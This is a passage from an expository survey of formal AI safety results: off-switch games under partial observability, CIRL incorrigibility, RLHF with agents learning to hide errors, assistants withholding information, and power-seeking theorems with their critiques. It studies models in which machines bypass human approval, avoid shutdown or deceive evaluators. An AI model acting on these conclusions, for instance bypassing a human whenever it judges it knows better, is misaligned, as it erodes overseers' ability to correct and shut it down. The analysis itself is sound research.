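The machine and the human receive the same payoff, because the machine's goal is to do what is best for her.

A rational human who knows U allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields the larger of U and 0, or max(U, 0) for short. This is at least U and at least 0 whatever U turns out to be, so the same is true on average:

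E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the average over the machine's probabilities. The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is better. Waiting is therefore never worse than either, and it is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

Suppose the machine believes there is a 90% chance that the flight is worth 10 to the human and a 10% chance that it is worth −10, perhaps because she has already booked one. Acting is worth 8 on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting for her decision is worth 9. Waiting is worth 1 more than acting because it gives her a chance to prevent the 10% risk of losing 10. Even a confident machine should wait, since waiting itself doesn't reduce the payoff and she will stop the machine only when stopping is better.

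The proof uses the human's knowledge of U at the step where waiting yields max(U, 0). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe her behaviour as a function from U to the probability that she lets the machine act, which assumes that she can respond to U itself. They stress that the link between U and her decision is crucial. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would give the machine a mixture of acting and switching off, whose expected value cannot exceed that of the better option.

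"The Off-Switch Game" mentions in a footnote that the two parties may know different things, but its example is a machine that lacks a fact the human has. The theorem covers that case but can fail when the machine has a fact the human lacks.

### The File Deletion Game

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) replace full observability with the more realistic assumption that each party sees only a signal about the state of the world. This is a correction in the sense of the previous section. The rest of the game is unchanged: there is one round, both parties receive the same payoff, the human is rational, and asking her does not reduce the payoff. They look for the optimal pair of policies, one for the human and one for the machine, that together give the highest average payoff.

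In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The machine obtains some code for the job. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the machine can tell which it has. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

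| Version (only the human sees it) | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a computer with version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 just fails to delete the files.

If the machine always waits, the human has to decide without knowing what kind of code it is. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she presses the switch. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she lets the machine run it. The two versions are equally likely, so the average payoff is 1.

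Now suppose the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits when the code is modern. Whenever the machine waits, the human makes the same choices as before. The payoffs in the four equally likely states are then 3, −1, 0 and 5, for an average of 7/4. No other pair of policies has as high an average. The whole gain comes from legacy code on version 1.0, where the human would have stopped the machine because she couldn't rule out that the code would crash her computer.

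Bypassing the human can still be a problem even though she is better off on average when this machine does it. Garber and colleagues argue that the payoffs in a model may leave out some of what a person cares about. In practice, an off switch is also mainly useful when something has gone wrong with the machine, and a machine that bypasses the switch whenever it knows better would presumably also do so when it wrongly believes it knows better.

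If the designers took away the option of acting unasked, the machine's best plan would be to switch itself off when it has legacy code and wait when it has modern code, for an average of 5/4. In this example, the restriction would keep the human in control but lower the average by half a point. Letting the machine tell her which kind of code it has would be better, because she could then allow exactly the compatible code, for an average of 2, and the machine could always wait.

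### The condition that replaces full observability

Garber and colleagues prove a more general form of the original theorem. They call the machine's observations redundant if they carry no information about the state beyond what the human's observations carry, meaning that the machine's observation O_A is independent of the state S given the human's observation O_H. If the machine's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the machine always waits.

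The reason is fairly simple. Let U now be the difference between the payoff from the action and the payoff from shutdown. No pair of policies can do better than a single decision-maker who sees both observations, and who would get

E[max(E[U | O_H, O_A], 0)]

on average. If O_A is redundant, it can be deleted from this formula without changing the value. What remains is E[max(E[U | O_H], 0)], which is exactly what the human achieves by deciding alone. So no plan beats always waiting.

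This result does not require the human to see the whole state or know the action's exact value. Even if neither party knows whether the flight will be delayed, the human can judge the machine's proposal as well as the machine can, provided it has no forecast that she lacks. In the opposite case, where the human's observations are redundant given the machine's, there is an optimal pair in which the machine never waits.

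The formulas also limit how much the machine can gain by not always waiting when its observations are not redundant. The gain cannot exceed the difference between the two averages, which is how much the human would gain from having the machine's information. In the File Deletion Game, this difference is 2 − 1 = 1, and the machine gains 3/4 by bypassing her. If the machine's private information would be worth little to the human, the machine can gain little by departing from always waiting.

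Redundancy is sufficient but not necessary for always waiting to be optimal. Always waiting is also optimal when the machine knows something about the state that the human doesn't, but that wouldn't change her decision if she knew it. One version of the next example is such a case.

### Why a better-informed human can get less deference

The machine does not necessarily wait more as the human learns more, even though it can always wait when she knows everything it knows. Garber and colleagues show this with a variant of the file game that has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code, A and B. As before, only the machine sees the type of code.

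| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If that digit is 2, she allows either type. If it is 1, running the code is worth −3/4 on average, so she stops it. Knowing the type would not change her mind, because type A is then worth −1/2 on average and type B −1. The machine does best by waiting with both types, which gives an average payoff of 1.

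If she can now see the full version number, she still stops the machine on version 1.0, but she allows it on version 1.1, where the code is worth +1/2 on average. Always waiting would now yield 7/6. The machine can get 4/3 by running type A without asking and waiting only with type B.

The better-informed human no longer stops type A code on version 1.1. When she saw only the first digit, running type A without asking her would have gained 1 on version 1.0 but lost 2 on version 1.1, where she would have stopped it. Once she sees the full number, she allows code on version 1.1 because she hopes for the +3 from type B. Acting without asking then loses the machine nothing on version 1.1 and still gains it 1 on version 1.0.

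The best average payoff rose from 1 to 4/3, and Garber and colleagues prove that more information can never lower it in optimal play. The amount of waiting follows no such rule, and giving the machine less information can also reduce it. In another of their examples, the machine can fix bugs in a programmer's code and sees whether there are few, some or many. Only the programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert. The machine waits when there are few or some bugs, and acts without asking when there are many. If it can no longer tell "some" from "many", it waits only when there are few.

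Limited communication has similar effects. In one game, the machine waits less if the human loses the ability to send it a one-bit message before they act. Without her hint, it switches itself off in cases where it would have acted or asked, so waiting less does not mean bypassing her here. In another game, the machine has three possible observations. If it can send no information, it always waits. With two possible messages, it reports which of two rare observations it has made and waits, but acts unasked on the third. With three messages, it can report everything and again always waits. With the given payoffs, always waiting ties for best when there are two messages, but raising one payoff by half breaks the tie and gives the intended result.

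The machine's waiting can be a signal to the human. If it waits only when it has modern code, then its waiting tells her that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues checked whether their results depend on a human clever enough to make this inference by substituting one who draws no conclusions from the machine's waiting. In the examples with version numbers and bugs, both parties behave exactly as before. For such a human, more information can even lower the average payoff.

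### What happened when the other assumptions went

Other authors have changed the remaining assumptions of the game, mostly one at a time. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey 2017) drops the assumption that human and machine have the same payoffs. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models to which the off-switch game belongs.) In Carey's examples, there is a one in ten chance that a programmer's sign error has corrupted the machine's reward function. The faulty machine prefers one action whatever the human turns out to value, so an order to shut down gives it no reason to stop. In half of these cases, she loses 50 if the machine takes that action. Since she can never gain more than 2, this 5% risk makes her average payoff negative however she plays. Hard-coding the machine to obey the shutdown command solves the problem in one version of the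 game, but the problem returns if the machine can avoid the states in which the command is available.

The assumption of common payoffs is thus substantive and demanding. The theorem's safety guarantee applies to a machine that is uncertain about people's goals in the right way, but not to one whose designers misspecified that uncertainty.

The model of human error had a more convenient form. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a human who sometimes presses the wrong button, mostly when little is at stake, and assumed that the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) derives an exact threshold for that case. Waiting is optimal when |μ| is at most σ²/(2β), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the machine's beliefs and β measures how error-prone the human is. The machine will therefore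 wait over a wider range of expected values if it is more uncertain or the human is more reliable.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) replaces both the normal distribution and the particular formula for errors. If the human's chance of error depends only on whether the action is good or bad, five numbers determine what the machine should do: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the human's reliability in each case. Waiting is better than acting when the harm the human would rightly prevent outweighs the benefit she would wrongly prevent. In the flight example, if she errs with probability e whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 9 − 10e and acting is worth 8, so the machine should act without waiting once she errs more than one time in ten. The trade-off between the machine's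 uncertainty and the human's reliability does not depend on the normal distribution, though the formula with σ² does.

The result also assumes that asking takes none of the human's time or attention. If asking takes time and attention worth c to her, waiting for her decision about the flight is worth 9 − c, so the machine asks only if c is below 1. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) argues that some loss of deference here is welcome, because a household robot that asked permission before picking up every mug would be useless. The paper also relaxes the assumption of a single round. After the human rejects one action and orders a shutdown, the machine may stay on to propose a better one. Adding a third answer, "wait", could repair this, because an order to shut down would then show that she does not want another proposal.

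Agrawal and colleagues added a second machine. If the value of both machines acting is the sum of what each would achieve alone, then machines that would each wait alone also wait as a pair. If the values combine differently, machines that would each wait alone may not wait as a pair. The conclusion about pairs therefore depends on adding the values, even though doing so looks like a harmless way to simplify the algebra.

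### Feedback from people who see only part of the result

Some theorems about training also assume that people see everything. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, people compare examples of a system's behaviour and the training favours what they prefer. Suppose the probability that a person prefers one sequence of events to another is a fixed increasing function of the difference between their total rewards. With unlimited comparisons, the differences can be calculated from the probabilities. This determines the total reward of every sequence up to an additive constant, which is enough to identify the best policy.

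*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) examines what happens when the human sees only part of each sequence and relies on beliefs about the rest. In one example, an agent installs software and can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the log shows nothing for a step, the human doesn't know whether the agent skipped the step or tried it, failed and hid the error. If the human thinks a hidden failure is unlikely enough, training teaches the agent to hide errors.

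Lang and colleagues derive their main theorem from the fact that a policy's apparent reward is its true reward, plus the average amount by which the human overestimates it, minus the average amount by which she underestimates it. A suboptimal policy can therefore look better to her than an optimal one only if she overestimates its reward more or underestimates it less. They call the first "deceptive inflation" and the second "overjustification", since in the second case the agent sacrifices true reward to make a good impression. They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, and it does not apply if a policy that looks best to the human is also truly best.

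One remedy is to correct the model of the human that the training procedure uses. Lang and colleagues did this in small simulations where they knew the human's beliefs exactly. Standard training found the best policy in none of their four cases, and the corrected version found it in three. In the fourth, the feedback left the human's goals ambiguous. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so no number of comparisons can show how the human would value the two outcomes separately.

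The human does not strictly need to observe everything here either. If she knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, apparent and true reward would be equal on average even if she observed nothing. Lang and colleagues regard this case as unrealistic, but it shows that the conclusion depends on her evaluations being accurate, and that observation is one way to make them accurate.

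### Assistants that hide information

An assistant may also be able to change what the human sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) asks whether an assistant that shares the human's goals would ever choose to give her less information when it could give her more without giving anything up. The paper proves that the assistant never needs to if it has no private information, meaning that its observations are a function of hers.

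The answer changes when the assistant has private information. Emmons and colleagues give an example in which a human asks for a list of the available versions of a software package and will install one of them. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, and it has no way to tell her. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. Each deletion hides something, but if the human knows the assistant's policy, the shortened list is more informative than the full one because it shows her which versions will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that an optimal assistant never has to withhold information when withholding is judged by the whole policy rather than by single actions.

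The assistant also has no need to hide anything if it can send the human unlimited information. The paper expresses doubt that this is enough in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

The guarantee for assistants without private information assumes that the human is rational. Suppose she must choose between two settings for a command, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability, and that she makes more mistakes when the expected values of her options are closer together. The assistant can show her a manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which tells her only which setting is better. With the summary, she always compares an expected 4 with 0, but with the manual she sometimes compares 1 with 0 and is then more likely to choose wrongly. Under the standard formula for such errors, with its parameter set to 1, she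 gets about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The assistant therefore withholds the details, although it knows nothing that she could not know. This result assumes that her chance of error depends only on the difference in value, and a real person might well find a clear manual no harder to follow than a summary.

### Which part of full observability was substantive

Full observability is partly a tractability assumption and partly a substantive one. Assuming that the human sees the entire state makes the proof more tractable, because the theorist can write the human's decision as a function of U without modeling her beliefs. The off-switch theorem still holds if she is ignorant of most of the world, as long as the machine knows nothing that she doesn't.

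The substantive part of full observability is the assumption that the machine has no relevant information that the human lacks. This assumption appears as redundant observations in the off-switch game and as the absence of private information in the result about hiding things. A single fact that only the machine knows, such as the type of some code, is enough to invalidate the conclusion that the machine can always wait. The assumption was hard to notice in the original proof because it was built into the notation for the human's policy instead of being stated as a separate condition.

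In Musgrave's terms, this part is best treated as a domain assumption, which limits the theorem to machines without an informational advantage. This limit excludes many of the machines for which an off switch matters most. Garber and colleagues point out that the concern over shutdown is largely about powerful systems, which may have more sensors than people and process observations much faster. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also treats their finding as directly relevant to the oversight of systems more capable than their overseers.

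Designers can respond in two ways. They can try to meet the theorem's assumptions by having the machine report what it knows, but the report has to contain everything that bears on the decision, and the human has to understand it. Or they can give the machine a different goal, so that its willingness to be switched off no longer depends on who knows more. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) takes the second approach in an adapted version of the partially observable game, with a penalty for first moves that permanently remove future options. The section on finite and infinite horizons examines what its guarantee requires when the interaction lasts more than one step.

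## Markov structure: the power-seeking theorems

The off-switch game concerns an agent that has the same goal as its human, whereas the shutdown theorem from the first section concerns agents with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves the theorem for Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the present state and action. It also assumes that the agent's goal gives each state a reward that doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Turner later showed that the conclusion holds without assuming that the agent acts optimally. But if a goal can depend on everything the agent has done, the tendency to avoid shutdown may disappear.

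### Counting rewards

Suppose a robot in a hall can either switch itself off or go to a landing, and from there enter a workshop, a library or a laundry. Once it is off or in one of those three rooms, it stays there. If it is very patient, it cares only about which of these four end states it reaches, like the robot in the first section. If the rewards of the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest reward. Going to the landing is then the best choice with probability 3/4.

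Turner and colleagues avoid probabilities by rearranging the rewards. If a reward function makes "off" the best end, swapping the rewards of "off" and the workshop makes the workshop the best end, so the robot goes to the landing. Swapping the reward of "off" with that of the library or the laundry also sends the robot to the landing. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has three variants that favour staying on. No variant is counted twice, because we can tell which swap produced it from the room with the highest reward.

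The orbit of a reward function is the set of all its rearrangements. One option "tends to be optimal" over another if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favour it as favour the other. This is a comparison of counts, and it becomes a claim about probability only if the rearrangements are equally likely, as they are when the rewards are independent draws from one distribution.

The general theorem compares two sets of ends, where an end can be a loop, such as moving between two rooms forever, as well as a single state. Ending up in the larger set tends to be optimal if relabelling the states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, and if neither set shares states with any other end. It follows that optimal agents tend not to stay forever in any given state, such as shutdown, when they could stay in others.

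"Power" in the paper's title also has an exact meaning:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from state s under the reward function R, and E averages over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for being in s, which the agent cannot change. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, the average of a single reward, because the robot has no choices there. The landing has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three rewards.

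The best plan does not always lead through the state with the most power. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, an early post about the theorem, gives the example of a school leaver who can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career and still allows college afterwards. If each career is equally likely to be the best, going straight to college is the right choice two times in three, although trade school keeps all three careers open. The 2021 paper includes an environment with this structure, so its title is a little stronger than its theorems. The conclusion about shutdown is unaffected, because a robot that is off cannot reach any other state later.

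### How patient the agent must be

The main theorem is about agents that maximize their average reward per step, which is the limit as γ approaches 1. For smaller γ, the landing's own reward matters too. Let h, m and o be the rewards of the landing, the best room and "off". Going to the landing is best when

(1 − γ)h + γm > o

With uniform rewards between 0 and 1, the probability of this is the average of the left side, 1/2 + γ/4. This is above one half for every γ above 0 and increases with γ, so in this example patience strengthens the tendency.

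The claim about every orbit is more demanding. Take the rewards 0, −1, −3, −7 and −100, and assign them to the landing, "off" and the three rooms in all 120 possible ways. When γ is close enough to 1, staying on is best in 90 of them. At γ = 1/2, staying on is best in only 54, and shutdown is best in the other 66. The single step on the landing then makes up half the weight in the value of staying on, so a bad reward there can outweigh a good room.

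Turner and colleagues also prove a result for every γ, but it requires the two options to match step by step. It would apply if the hall had a door straight into one of the rooms, since the robot could then reach that room as quickly as it could switch itself off. They acknowledge that such symmetries are hard to satisfy. Assuming high patience removes this requirement, because the theorem can then ignore the route and count only where the robot can end up.

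### The agent need not be optimal

The swapping argument requires only that swapping the rewards changes the robot's choice, so the robot doesn't have to pick the best end. A robot that always picks the worst of the four ends also goes to the landing three times in four, and so does one that picks an end at random.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) turns this observation into a theorem. Let θ be the parameters that set an agent's goal, such as the list of rewards. A decision procedure is n-retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if, whenever it favours A, n rearrangements of θ make it favour B instead. The rearrangements must be among the parameters the theorist allows, and all of them must be different, even those that come from different starting values of θ. If the procedure is n-retargetable, at least n times as many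 members of each orbit favour B as favour A. In the hall, A is "off", B is the three rooms and n is 3. The 2021 theorem had guaranteed only that at least as many members would favour the larger set as the smaller one.

Some procedures are not retargetable. A trivial example is one that chooses shutdown whatever its parameters are. Another is the training of DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. The game has many more screens outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that maximizes the reward assigned to the screen at step 1,000 leaves the room for most reward functions. DQN explores too little to find the way out whatever the reward, so its training is not retargetable in this respect. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will be more retargetable, since an algorithm is more useful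 if people can direct it to different tasks.

Optimality was a tractability assumption in the 2021 theorem, and the later proof does not need it. This makes the result relevant to more systems, because no trained system is optimal in a complicated environment. But retargeting has to change how the agent values outcomes, rather than how it values individual actions. Suppose that four of the five actions at the start of the game kill the player. An agent that assigns random values to outcomes will usually survive, because survival lets it reach many more outcomes. If it instead assigned random values to the five actions, it would pick a fatal one four times in five.

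### Goals about states and goals about histories

An MDP gives the agent actions in every state, even after shutdown. Suppose a robot first chooses between "off" and the landing, then chooses among three actions. The actions do nothing if the robot is off, but each leads to a different room if it is on the landing. The whole interaction can therefore go in six ways, three after each first choice.

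Suppose the robot's goal instead assigns an independent random number to each of these six histories, rather than to each state. The best history is equally likely to be any of the six, so the robot stays on with probability 1/2. The building is the same and the robot still chooses optimally, so the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears only because the kind of goal has changed.

A longer version of the example separates two parts of the assumption. Suppose the robot makes five choices after the first, rather than just one, and can change rooms each time. The table gives the probability that staying on is best, ignoring the landing's own reward.

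| The goal assigns a random number to | One later choice | Five later choices |
|---|---|---|
| each state, and adds the numbers up | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| each sequence of states | 3/4 | 243/244 |
| each sequence of states and actions | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the goal assigns a number to each state, moving between rooms is never better than staying in the best one, so only three ways of staying on matter, one for each room. If the goal can rank whole sequences of states, the robot can choose from 3⁵ = 243 sequences when it stays on, but has only one when it is off. If the goal can also take actions into account, the robot has 243 histories whether it is on or off.

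State-based reward therefore combines a tractability assumption with a substantive one. The tractability assumption is that the agent scores each state separately and adds up the scores. The conclusion does not need this assumption, and here it becomes stronger without it. The substantive assumption is that the goal ignores the agent's actions except for their effects on the state. Turner has drawn the same comparison, describing the tendency as moderate for goals about states, strong for goals about sequences of observations, and nonexistent for goals about sequences of observations and actions. The tendency disappears in the last case because, in any deterministic world with the same number of actions everywhere, each goal that ranks a history with shutdown highest has a counterpart that ranks a history without shutdown highest, and vice versa.

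Few designers would want a robot to care which useless button it presses after shutdown, so a uniform distribution over all such goals is a strange model of real systems. The example is still a counterexample to the claim that optimal behaviour alone leads to shutdown avoidance. That conclusion also requires goals that are roughly indifferent to what happens after shutdown.

Including the whole history in each state turns any goal about histories into a goal about states, but it does not avoid the issue. Each useless action after shutdown then leads to a new state, so "off" is no longer a single end state. The same thing happens if a chatbot's state is modeled as all the text so far and the conversation can continue even after the user leaves. Every message leaves equally many continuations open, so an optimal chatbot with a random goal has no tendency to prefer one message over another.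 If the model instead covers the computers and people around the chatbot, shutdown can again be a single end state, and the theorem may apply.

### Goals that depend on a few features

Real objectives also tend to be less flexible than a reward function that can give every state its own number. A game-playing agent gets points for eating dots or scoring touchdowns, and most rearrangements of its rewards would be goals that nobody would specify. If the robot's goal depends only on whether it is on or off, there are just two numbers to rearrange, and the robot stays on for half of the arrangements, however many rooms the building has.

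Turner has worked out that the argument still holds for goals based on features, provided the swaps turn one plausible goal into another. This is the 2022 theorem's condition on allowed parameters. Using features can also strengthen the tendency. In one of Turner's examples, an agent can go left, where it finds only triangles, or right, where it can reach a circle or a star. If its goal depends only on shapes, at least two thirds of the arrangements favour going right, while the theorem for separate states guarantees only half.

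The signs of the rewards can matter too. Suppose an agent playing the strategy game *StarCraft II* is rewarded with a weighted sum of the resources it has at the end. If any weight is positive, the agent should gather that resource, which requires staying alive. If all the weights are negative, it should throw its resources away, after which it has no reason to care whether it loses. Predicting what the agent will do therefore depends on which weights its designers might choose. Turner thinks that people can specify a wide enough range of objectives for the argument to work in the appropriate situations. This is plausible for systems that people use for many tasks, but it is a claim about designers that the theorem does not establish.

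### Noise, loops and ways back

The theorem also requires the environment to contain sets of ends that match exactly, and one critic argued in an online exchange with Turner that randomness usually prevents this. The 2021 paper concludes that in the video game *Pac-Man*, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid immediate death. But if a ghost moves at random and its position is part of the state, a surviving player cannot reach any particular final state with certainty. Immediate death does lead to one particular final state, so no relabelling can turn it into one of the ends of survival, and the theorem does not apply.

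When the robot's moves have random outcomes, the theorem no longer applies, and its conclusion can be false. Suppose the robot on the landing reaches the room it aims for 90% of the time and each of the other two rooms 5% of the time. With uniform random rewards between 0 and 1, staying on is still best with a probability of about 0.71. But suppose three of the four ends have a reward of 1 and the fourth has a reward of −100. The robot stays on if "off" has the −100. In the other three arrangements, one of the rooms has it, and the 5% risk of ending up there forever makes shutdown better. Most arrangements in this orbit favour shutdown because "off" is the only end the robot can be sure of reaching.

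Turner and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that irregular randomness can make the required symmetry hard to satisfy. Turner answered in the exchange that most environments people think about seem to have the right symmetries, and that the theory had been useful for reasoning about new ones. He may be right, but the noisy landing example shows that near-symmetry is not enough for the claim about every orbit. The claim about average probability is weaker and seems less sensitive to noise.

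The critic also objected that the theorems do not cover states from which the agent can take a reversible action, and may fail in worlds with loops. One example was a car on a one-way street with five parking spaces, the last of which stands for shutdown. At each step the car can stay or move forward. A patient car in the first space keeps the most options by staying there, but for four out of five random goals the best space is further on. Turner agreed that in this case the action that keeps the most power is not optimal for most goals. The theorem compares two actions that lead to separate sets of outcomes, whereas a car that waits can still reach everything it could have reached by moving.

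Turner added that the car still ends up in the last space for only a minority of goals. Shutdown also meets the condition about separate ends automatically, since an agent that is off can do nothing else. If the robot can walk back from the landing to the hall, going to the landing no longer rules out switching itself off later, so the result about its first action does not apply, but the corollary about where it finally stays still applies. Turner accepted that the paper should have explained the conditions more clearly. The critic had complained partly that readers had to understand about twenty definitions to learn which environments the theorems covered, and might assume that they covered nearly all.

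### Goals that training leaves open

Counting all possible reward functions seems a poor way to predict what a trained system will do, because training is meant to select some goals over others. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) count only the "training-compatible goal set", which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Their example is the game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training. An agent whose goal is the coin and one whose goal is the end of the level behave identically in training, and differ only when someone moves the coin.

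Suppose the trained agent is in a new state, where it can either shut down or go on to other states that it never visited in training. The training rewards don't constrain the rewards of these new states, so swapping those rewards always gives another goal in the goal set, and the 2022 theorem applies. If the agent can reach and keep returning to n states, and is patient enough that the discounted number of visits to each is above 1, it avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals. For the rooms in the hall example, the discounted number of visits is γ/(1 − γ), so γ must be above 1/2. With three rooms, the fraction is again 3/4.

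The proof relies on two assumptions about rewards that the 2021 theorem did not need. The agent receives the shutdown reward only once but can collect a room's reward repeatedly, and no reward is negative. The second assumption is substantive in this model, though it may look like a choice of scale. If every state had a reward of −1, the agent would receive −1 in total by shutting down and −1 at every step by staying on, so it would shut down. Rearranging equal rewards changes nothing, so shutdown would be optimal for every reward function in the orbit. In the 2021 model, the agent receives the "off" reward at every step, as with any other end, so adding the same number to every reward does not change which policy is optimal.

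Krakovna and Kramar list this assumption among those they would like to see relaxed. They also list the assumption that the agent cannot return to any state it knew in training. Without it, a swap could change what the agent should have done in training, and so remove the goal from the set compatible with that training. They further list the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all, and that this goal is a random member of the compatible set. This last assumption matters most for turning a count of goals into a prediction. Most people would expect an agent that learned to fetch coins in a thousand levels to keep fetching coins in the next one, although countless other goals fit the same training.

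### Whether the count predicts behaviour

The philosopher David Thorstad has made that kind of doubt into a general criticism of the power-seeking theorems. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them;
- many agents will pursue power;
- many agents will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

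Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank for it, because they also care about other things. Arguments that AI threatens human survival need the third claim. The theorems mostly support conclusions about shutdown and keeping options open. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they state that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. On this point, Thorstad's criticism applies more to how people use the theorem than to the theorem itself.

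Thorstad (2024) also objects that the theorems assume nothing about the people who design the agent. Thorstad draws on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that agents with random desires share only a few general tendencies, which are to leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep more choices open. Turner and colleagues had partly conceded the point about designers. They wrote that designers try to specify good rewards, so one should not expect an arbitrary reward function, but that harmful ones may still be hard to avoid. Thorstad replies that this difficulty needs a separate argument.

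Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects more directly to the step from counting rearrangements to predicting behaviour. In the paper's example, a person could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500 respectively. A crime has the highest value in 18 of the 24 possible arrangements of these numbers. This doesn't show that the person could easily have become a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make that more likely. An agent acts on the values it has, and the number of other possible arrangements matters only if its upbringing or training could easily have produced them.

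Thorstad's other example replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of connected states in which the agent can do only harmless things, such as counting sheep. In the hall, a Dreamland with four states would contain the best end with probability 4/7. If the theorem predicts behaviour, designers could make agents harmless by adding more states to Dreamland. If it seems obvious that a sensible agent would regard all of Dreamland's states as much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

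The second answer is surely right, and it makes the number of ends depend on features, since it depends on which differences the agent cares about. A defender of the theorem therefore has to explain why real agents would care about differences between the rooms but not between sheep. One reasonable explanation is that people build systems to bring about particular results in the world, and a system that is off usually brings about none of them. But this is an argument about why people build AI systems, and someone who accepts it has less need of the count.

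Defenders can use Krakovna and Kramar's theorem to partly answer the objection about training. Treating all the goals that training leaves open alike is less arbitrary than treating all reward functions alike. Thorstad replies that capable systems generalize sensibly. As evidence, the 2026 paper reports that GPT-4o, asked to imagine itself as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, refused to give people tumours for research. Such an answer shows that a chatbot can identify what people would consider wrong, but it is much weaker evidence about what a system would do while pursuing a goal of its own.

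*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a middle position. It accepts that results based on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to the general claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. It argues that the claim has some truth but is limited in how well it can predict what future systems will do, and that such results are more likely to be predictive if those systems have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

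### Goals in the proof and goals in machines

The proof needs state-based rewards for mathematical reasons, but only studying a real system can show whether its goals are state-based. A theorem that assumes such goals is therefore no evidence that language models have them. Equally, showing that a model's goals partly concern its own conduct does not show that it will accept shutdown.

Suppose the robot in the hall also values obeying an order to switch itself off. If obeying earns a fixed reward once, a patient enough robot will disobey whenever a room is better than "off", because the room's advantage adds up at every step. The probability of staying on remains close to 3/4. If having obeyed instead earns an extra half point at every later step, and the other rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the probability falls to about 27%. The robot's tendency to stay on therefore depends on how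 much it cares about distant results compared with its own conduct, and neither a purely state-based nor a purely history-based model can represent that balance.

A comment under the post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* similarly distinguishes caring about the future from caring exclusively about the distant future. It argues that training a language model to be helpful and honest also makes it prefer to remain so, and that some of the usual instrumental goals follow from that preference. This is a better argument for applying the theorem to current systems than the count of reward functions, because it starts from what training might produce. But researchers would have to measure whether training does instil such a preference, and how strongly the model weighs it against following instructions.

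Turner's view on this point has changed. A footnote in Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 paper cites Turner's argument that reward in training changes an agent's behaviour without necessarily becoming what the agent pursues. Turner has since written that a critic was right to call it misguided to think about optimal policies at all, and that the 2021 paper strongly encouraged the mistake of treating reward as the agent's goal. Turner still finds the theorems interesting as results about utility functions that a system might use internally when it plans. On this reading, the numbers in the proof represent whatever a trained system plans for, which may have little to do with the reward its designers wrote down. Turner prefers the 2022 version because it has some chance of applying to realistic training.

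## Discounting: patience before shutdown and errors in inferred goals

The discount factor γ keeps an infinite sum of rewards finite. In two alignment results, γ, or the patience it represents, also affects the conclusion. The first result is about what a patient agent would give up to influence its own shutdown, and it depends on patience but not on geometric discounting. In the second, an analyst infers a person's goals from her behaviour. If the analyst assumes a slightly wrong γ, the inferred goals can, in the worst case, favour the wrong one of two plans.

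### What a patient agent will give up

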